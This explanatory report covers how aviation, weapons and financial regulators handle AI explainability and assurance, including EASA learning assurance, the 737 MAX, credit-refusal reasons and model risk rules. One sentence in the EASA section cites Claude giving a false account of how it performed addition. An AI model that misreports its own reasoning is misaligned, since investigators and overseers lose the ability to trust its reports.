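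Engineers following DO-178C break each requirement into smaller ones, write code for them, and link every requirement to the code and the tests. Ground spoilers, for example, are panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing, and opening them in the air could cause a crash. A requirement might state that they open only if both main wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle. For the most critical software, engineers must show that each condition affects the result by itself:

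| Left wheel down | Right wheel down | Throttle at idle | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stay closed |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stay closed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stay closed |

Each of the last three tests differs from the first in one condition and gives a different result. If the programmer had forgotten the right wheel, the third test would reveal the mistake. A rule like this with ten conditions would need only 11 tests out of 1,024 possible combinations.

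Engineers also trace the code back to the requirements, and they must remove or justify any code that no requirement calls for. Such a review might have caught the step in New York's DNA program that dropped data, because someone would have had to explain why it was there.

Engineers cannot trace a trained network from requirements to code in this way. For example, if a network has to recognise runways in pictures from an aircraft's camera, engineers can trace the code that multiplies and adds, but no line of it describes a runway. A single picture might be enough to run every line, so a test that does this would reveal almost nothing about how the network handles a runway in low sun. Engineers also cannot identify a weight that serves no requirement, because each weight contributes to many outputs. Much of what the network should do is specified only by the pictures that engineers chose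 for training.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance", which extends the chain of evidence to the data. Engineers first define the conditions in which the neural network must work. They then show that the training data cover those conditions, test the network on separate data, and check it again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. If the network has to find runways in snow at dusk, an assessor should be able to see which pictures of snow at dusk the engineers used for training and which they kept for testing.

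This restores part of the chain, but it does not show what the network learned from the pictures. The network might be recognising the approach lights instead of the runway. EASA therefore also wants explainability, and distinguishes what engineers and investigators need from what crews need. An engineer could edit the lights out of the test pictures and see whether the network still finds the runway. A pilot about to land needs something shorter, such as a warning that glare is obscuring the camera's view. Doctors in the CORA trial often accepted wrong answers that seemed well supported, so makers should test these messages on pilots in a simulator before relying on them.

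EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They set general standards for systems that assist people or work with them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt these standards to particular areas of aviation. As of September 2026, the agency had not published its responses to comments on the first proposal, so the domain-specific rules are still only planned.

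In June 2026 EASA also extended its technical guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent. Explanations on a cockpit screen cannot serve as a safeguard when nobody is there to read them, so records for investigators become more important. Eding Yi's World Economic Forum article *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026) proposes recording the information a system received, the alternatives it considered and why it chose one of them. Recording the first two is feasible for many systems, but recording the reason for a choice is much harder for a neural network, as Claude's false account of how it did addition showed.

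### The 737 MAX

Tracing code to requirements does not help if the requirements are wrong. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a conventional program with no neural network, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, although MCAS had done what its designers specified.

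Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to leave it out of the pilots' manual. During development, Boeing also expanded MCAS to move the tail much further and act at lower speeds. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training-requirements group about this change. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

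A US House committee found that Boeing had also kept a test result from the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds.

Pilots needed a page explaining what MCAS did and how to stop it. The FAA needed the simulator result and an accurate account of the expanded design, including its dependence on one sensor. Publishing the source code would have been a clumsy way to reveal these dangers. An expert could have worked out some of this, but would have had no reason to look without knowing that MCAS had changed.

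### Weapons and the people allowed to check them

Witnesses to the 2018 Lords inquiry named weapons as an area that needed intelligible AI. In *Proceed with Caution*, a December 2023 report on AI in weapon systems, another Lords committee urged the government to keep weapons under human control at every stage of their life cycle and to seek an international ban on AI in the control of nuclear weapons.

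The committee also asked for a working definition of an autonomous weapon, which the government declined to adopt. Parliament cannot ask how many autonomous weapons the forces have if the ministry can decide case by case what counts as one. New York's hiring law had the same weakness. The committee accepted that some information must stay secret, but wanted Parliament to receive enough to scrutinise policy, and warned against using secrecy to avoid accountability.

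The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Britain's 2022 defence policy similarly requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. It adds that absolute transparency about how every system works is neither desirable nor practicable. The Lords committee reached a similar conclusion about full technical transparency in 2018.

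These policies are a form of tiered disclosure within the ministry. An operator may need to know that a system confuses ambulances with army lorries in heavy rain, while a commander needs to know the conditions in which it has been tested, so it is reasonable to give them different information. But the ministry decides what "appropriate" and "relevant" mean, and usually also whether a weapon has met the standard.

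Secrecy is easier to justify for weapons than for lending or medicine. An enemy that learned which patterns fool a weapon's target recognition could paint them on its own vehicles. Testers also cannot sample the conditions of a future war, because the enemy will try to create ones that nobody tested. Publishing a list of a weapon's known failures could therefore be dangerous for as long as the weapon is in use.

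The drawback is that the kinds of outsiders who found faults in other sectors have no access to military systems. University researchers could measure how badly the sepsis alarm performed because they had their own patients' records, and a defendant's experts found the undisclosed step in the DNA program because a judge let them examine it. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its inspectors cannot check them either.

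An accident can force disclosure. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, partly because its criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Ministry of Defence published a summary that included this finding. Such an investigation is much less likely when a weapon misidentifies civilians in enemy territory than when it kills an ally's airmen.

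Governments could reduce the problem without publishing anything sensitive by giving security clearance to testers who do not answer to the people buying the weapon. The Pentagon has such an office, which reports to Congress, but it cut the office's staff by about half in 2025. A parliamentary committee could also hear evidence in private, though its members would need technical staff to help them challenge what officials told them.

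International rules for autonomous weapons will be harder to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a human to approve each target can look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing such rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

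Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial answer in 2013. A state would keep a sealed record of the human decision behind each attack and disclose only the record's hash, as in the sealed commitments proposed for lenders. If another state questioned an attack, inspectors could check whether that one record had been changed, but they would still have to establish that it was originally true.

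## What must lenders, insurers and banks explain?

Few outsiders can check a weapon, but government supervisors have long inspected banks' files, and lenders in Europe and the United States must explain refusals to customers. A refused customer wants to know why one application failed, while a supervisor wants to know how a model behaves across thousands of loans and whether the bank would notice if the model started to go wrong.

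### A contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court papers as CK. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit scores, had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the scoring company sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

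Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain its logic. The company objected that the logic was a trade secret, but lost in court in October 2019. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the judgment, then decided that the company had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing new. She sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted her to see a year of scores calculated by the same rule.

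The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what EU data protection law required. The judges reasoned that people need an explanation so that they can contest a decision. The company must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that shows CK which of her data it used, however complicated the calculation is. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must also explain why the real result differed from the one it sent her.

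The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The invented lender could meet this standard with a counterfactual explanation if it also listed the income and debt it had used. Lenders can produce such explanations for neural networks too, so the ruling does not ban black boxes. The ruling requires much less than the "full and satisfactory explanation" that the Lords committee wanted.

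CK could not have checked such a statement herself, and the company had already sent her one score that contradicted its decision. The ruling only partly solves this problem. The judges held that EU law does not allow Austria's general rule denying access where it would compromise a trade secret. Instead, a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. But somebody has to bring the case, and CK's dispute was still going more than five years after she first won.

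The right covers only fully automated decisions, but in a 2023 case about the German scoring company SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A scoring company is therefore not exempt from the duty just because another business sends the refusal.

### Specific reasons in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants who are refused credit to the lender's specific principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant missed the minimum score. But the official commentary on Regulation B states that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

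A refusal letter might cite "excessive obligations in relation to income" without giving a figure, so an applicant might not realise that a clerk had mistyped their debt. Americans can get a free copy of a credit bureau's report if a lender used it to refuse them, but other data may be harder to see. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that when a lender refuses someone after reviewing their rental history, their rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has warned that rental and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending.

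The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, once explained in two circulars how the duty applied to AI. In the first, from 2022, it said that lenders could not excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of their models. In the second, CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not use the checklist on its sample forms if no item accurately described the reason. For instance, if a model refused someone because of their profession, ticking "insufficient income" would probably break the rule.

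The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, which the law firm Morgan Lewis updated in April 2026, lists no active guidance on algorithmic refusals. The Act and the duty in Regulation B remain, so lenders must still give specific reasons for a refusal, whatever model they use. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how to keep using withdrawn interpretations in court. The practical loss is probably weaker enforcement, since Morgan Lewis also reports that the CFPB has dropped most of its enforcement actions.

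Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a lawsuit filed in October over three Regulation B protections that the CFPB has removed or narrowed. The bureau's November 2025 proposal dealt with policies that disadvantage a group unintentionally, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes. It did not propose ending the duty to give reasons. But the reasons given to one applicant cannot show whether a lender refuses one group more often than another, so they are a poor substitute for rules against group disparities.

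Colorado is going further than federal law. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Applicants could then catch errors such as the mistyped debt. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the rules also cover those two activities.

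### Turning a score into reasons

The commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to pick reasons from a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons. Suppose that people who just passed at the invented lender have an average income of 36 and debt of 13, while all applicants average 32 and 6.

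| | Points for income | Points for debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 60 | −42 | 18 |
| Average of those who just passed | 72 | −39 | 33 |
| Average of all applicants | 64 | −18 | 46 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant scores 12 points lower on income and 3 points lower on debt, so the main reason is low income. Compared with everyone, the applicant scores 4 points lower on income and 24 points lower on debt, so the main reason is high debt. Both methods follow the commentary. This lender could list both factors, but a lender with 40 inputs and room for four reasons would leave out most of them, and which ones it left out would depend on the comparison it chose.

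A neural network does not assign separate points to each input, so the lender needs another way to divide the score among them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a British survey in which SHAP was one of the two explanation methods financial firms used most. SHAP's results depend on the comparison group and cannot reliably show whether paying off debt would help the applicant. Before sending a letter, a lender could test each reason by changing that input to a more typical value and rerunning the model. If the score barely changed, that reason would be of little use to the applicant.

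### What a supervisor checks

Banks use model risk management to limit the harm from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. At the invented lender, the documentation would record what the formula predicts, where its data came from and where the formula might fail, such as outside the one prosperous region where all the past borrowers lived. Someone who did not build the formula would then validate it by questioning its design and testing it on loans the developers had not used. After launch, the lender would monitor the results. If the formula predicted that 4% of borrowers would default and 7% did, the lender would have to adjust it or stop using it.

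A bank can have complete access to its own model and still validate it badly. In 2012 a JPMorgan trading office adopted a new model for estimating how much it could lose. The bank's own inquiry later found that a spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the spreadsheet gave 2 ÷ 10 = 20% instead of 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. The bank's reviewers had approved the model. The office later lost more than $6 billion. The error did not cause the losses by itself, but it made the trades look safer than they were.

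American regulators replaced their main 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps documentation, validation and monitoring, and calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent and influential enough to get a model changed. If a model's theory is hard to evaluate, validators may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others, so nobody has to trace every output.

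The new guidance is weak because it is unenforceable and excludes both generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe or unlawful practices that result. Regulators also plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

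On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" here means AI, a usage taken from a recent executive order. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework covers credit decisions and AI agents, and banks may classify uses by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much control the AI has. The framework creates no new duties for banks, but *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that they usually follow such guidance closely.

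The campaign group Better Markets complained that the OCC's AI guidance for banks ignores the risk of AI refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group also wants independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. American applicants already have a right to reasons, so the audits would add more than the guarantee. An auditor could check whether the reasons in a bank's letters match what its model does, which applicants cannot do.

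| US federal rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit | In force |
| CFPB circulars on AI and reasons, 2022 and 2023 | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| OCC guidance on examining credit-scoring models, 1997 | Rescinded in April 2026 |
| Model risk guidance, 2011 | Replaced in April 2026 |
| Model risk guidance, 2026 | Current, but unenforceable |
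| OCC framework on AI, 2026 | Current, for examiners, with no new duties for banks |

### Rules that could exclude the best models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States in September 2025, before the American changes. Few of the guidelines mentioned explainability, but many implied it. For example, directors had to understand models well enough to challenge them, and documents had to set out each model's logic. Read strictly, such rules require a bank to show how a model reached its result. No bank can fully do that for a deep neural network, so strict enforcement would prevent banks from using these networks even if they predicted losses better.

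Under the guidelines, banks should also check riskier models more thoroughly, and a model's complexity counts towards its risk. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, this makes explainability matter most for the models that lack it. That is reasonable, since a bank should want more evidence about a model it understands poorly. But it becomes a problem if supervisors accept only explanations as evidence, because nobody can produce them for these models.

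Models bought from a supplier are harder to explain, because the supplier may refuse to reveal how it built or trained them, even to the independent validators that some countries require. In such cases, the 2011 American guidance let banks rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how the outputs change. Japan accepts validation based on the best available information. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must treat any supplier's model it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose. This requirement gives suppliers a reason to disclose more, but applied literally it would rule out every large language model, since even the developers do not fully understand them.

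Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise. Supervisors would demand more explanation for uses such as lending than for internal tools, and developers would have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performed than simpler ones. This resembles Rudin's weaker rule. A bank could then use a model that fell somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance was "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, supervisors could require:

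- repeated tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent results;
- continuous monitoring, better control of data and human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme conditions;
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if a serious flaw appears.

The waiver would apply only if the shortfall in explainability was limited. The Swiss commentary *Explainability of an AI system* (cdbf.ch) rightly advises caution about that notion. No accepted scale exists for measuring the shortfall. Human oversight is also a doubtful safeguard, because clinicians in Jabbour's trial did poorly at correcting a biased model. Circuit breakers are more dependable because they do not require anyone to understand the model. For example, a lender could halt automatic approvals if the approval rate jumped from 60% to 80% in a day. But that breaker would not detect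 a model that had treated one district unfairly from the start.

### Limiting the damage with capital

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses if borrowers default. Regulators let some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank has an incentive not to question it.

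Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing banks to use complex AI to calculate their required capital only for certain types of risk and loans, or applying a stricter output floor. In Basel III, the international banking standard, the floor stops a bank's modelled figure for its risk-adjusted loans from falling below 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard method. If the standard method gives £100 million and a neural network gives £50 million, the bank must use £72.5 million. If it must hold capital equal to 8% of that figure, it needs £5.8 million, rather than the £4 million it would need without the floor.

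| Method | Adjusted value of loans | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | £100 million | £8 million |
| Neural network, no floor | £50 million | £4 million |
| Neural network, 72.5% floor | £72.5 million | £5.8 million |
| Neural network, invented 85% floor | £85 million | £6.8 million |

The floor limits how much capital the network can save the bank, no matter how wrong the network is. A short list of acne creams limits the harm from an AI's prescriptions in the same way. A supervisor can enforce the floor without knowing anything about the network. But a bank with an accurate model must also hold the extra capital, which weakens its reason to build one. The floor also doesn't help a customer whom the model wrongly refuses.

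### Simpler models for insurance

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published guidance on AI in July 2025, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. It advises supervisors to require meaningful explanations from insurers, especially when AI materially affects customers or an insurer's ability to pay claims. If the risks are high or the explanation tools are too limited, insurers could consider simpler models, though the guidance does not ban complex ones.

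Another option is to use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. An insurer might set car premiums with a readable formula and run a neural network alongside it. If the network predicted far more claims from drivers of a particular van than the formula did, staff could investigate and add the van to the formula. Staff could still explain each customer's price, and the insurer would get some of the network's benefit. This would work less well if the network's advantage came from thousands of small interactions that no short formula could copy.

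The guidance also illustrates how SHAP might be used to show a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on their premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. These numbers are easy to read, but a customer thinking of moving house would learn more from a quote for the new address.

### Canada and Britain

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor issued its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. The guideline covers AI, applies to both banks and insurers, and takes effect on 1 May 2027. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, July 2026) reported that firms had less than a year left to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. An earlier draft of the guideline called for validators to make sure that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model. That test is more workable than tracing every output, because a director and a data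 scientist can need different levels of detail.

Britain relies mainly on general financial rules. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury for a wait-and-see approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they are responsible for. British rules already hold named managers accountable for parts of a firm's business. Managers who cannot find out what a supplier's model does may still be accountable for its use, which gives them a strong personal reason to insist on better information.

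The committee also wanted regulators to run stress tests designed around AI, and the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision. Direct supervision would help with models that banks buy from suppliers, because a regulator can demand information that a supplier might refuse to give a small bank.

### Has finance managed without full technical transparency?

None of these rules requires a lender to let customers trace its model's calculations, and supervisors mostly accept tests and documents instead. Such evidence can settle a serious dispute, as an inquiry into the Apple Card showed. In November 2019 a software developer complained that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination by Goldman Sachs, the bank behind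 the card, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The regulator answered the question about discrimination without having to publish the model, but customers might have been less suspicious if the bank had explained its decisions properly from the start.

Finance is therefore reasonable evidence that sector rules can govern high-stakes decisions without full technical transparency, provided that supervisors can get the records and are willing to use them. It is much weaker evidence about safety-critical uses, where failures can cause deaths that no financial reserve can reverse. A lender's capital can absorb its losses, and it finds out within a few years which borrowers default, whereas nobody can wait for a similar number of plane crashes to validate an autopilot.

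Even for lending, there is little evidence of how often explanations help customers overturn mistakes. Researchers could use Colorado's new law to find out, by comparing how many refusals lenders reverse there after customers correct their data with how many they reverse in states where applicants receive only a list of reasons.
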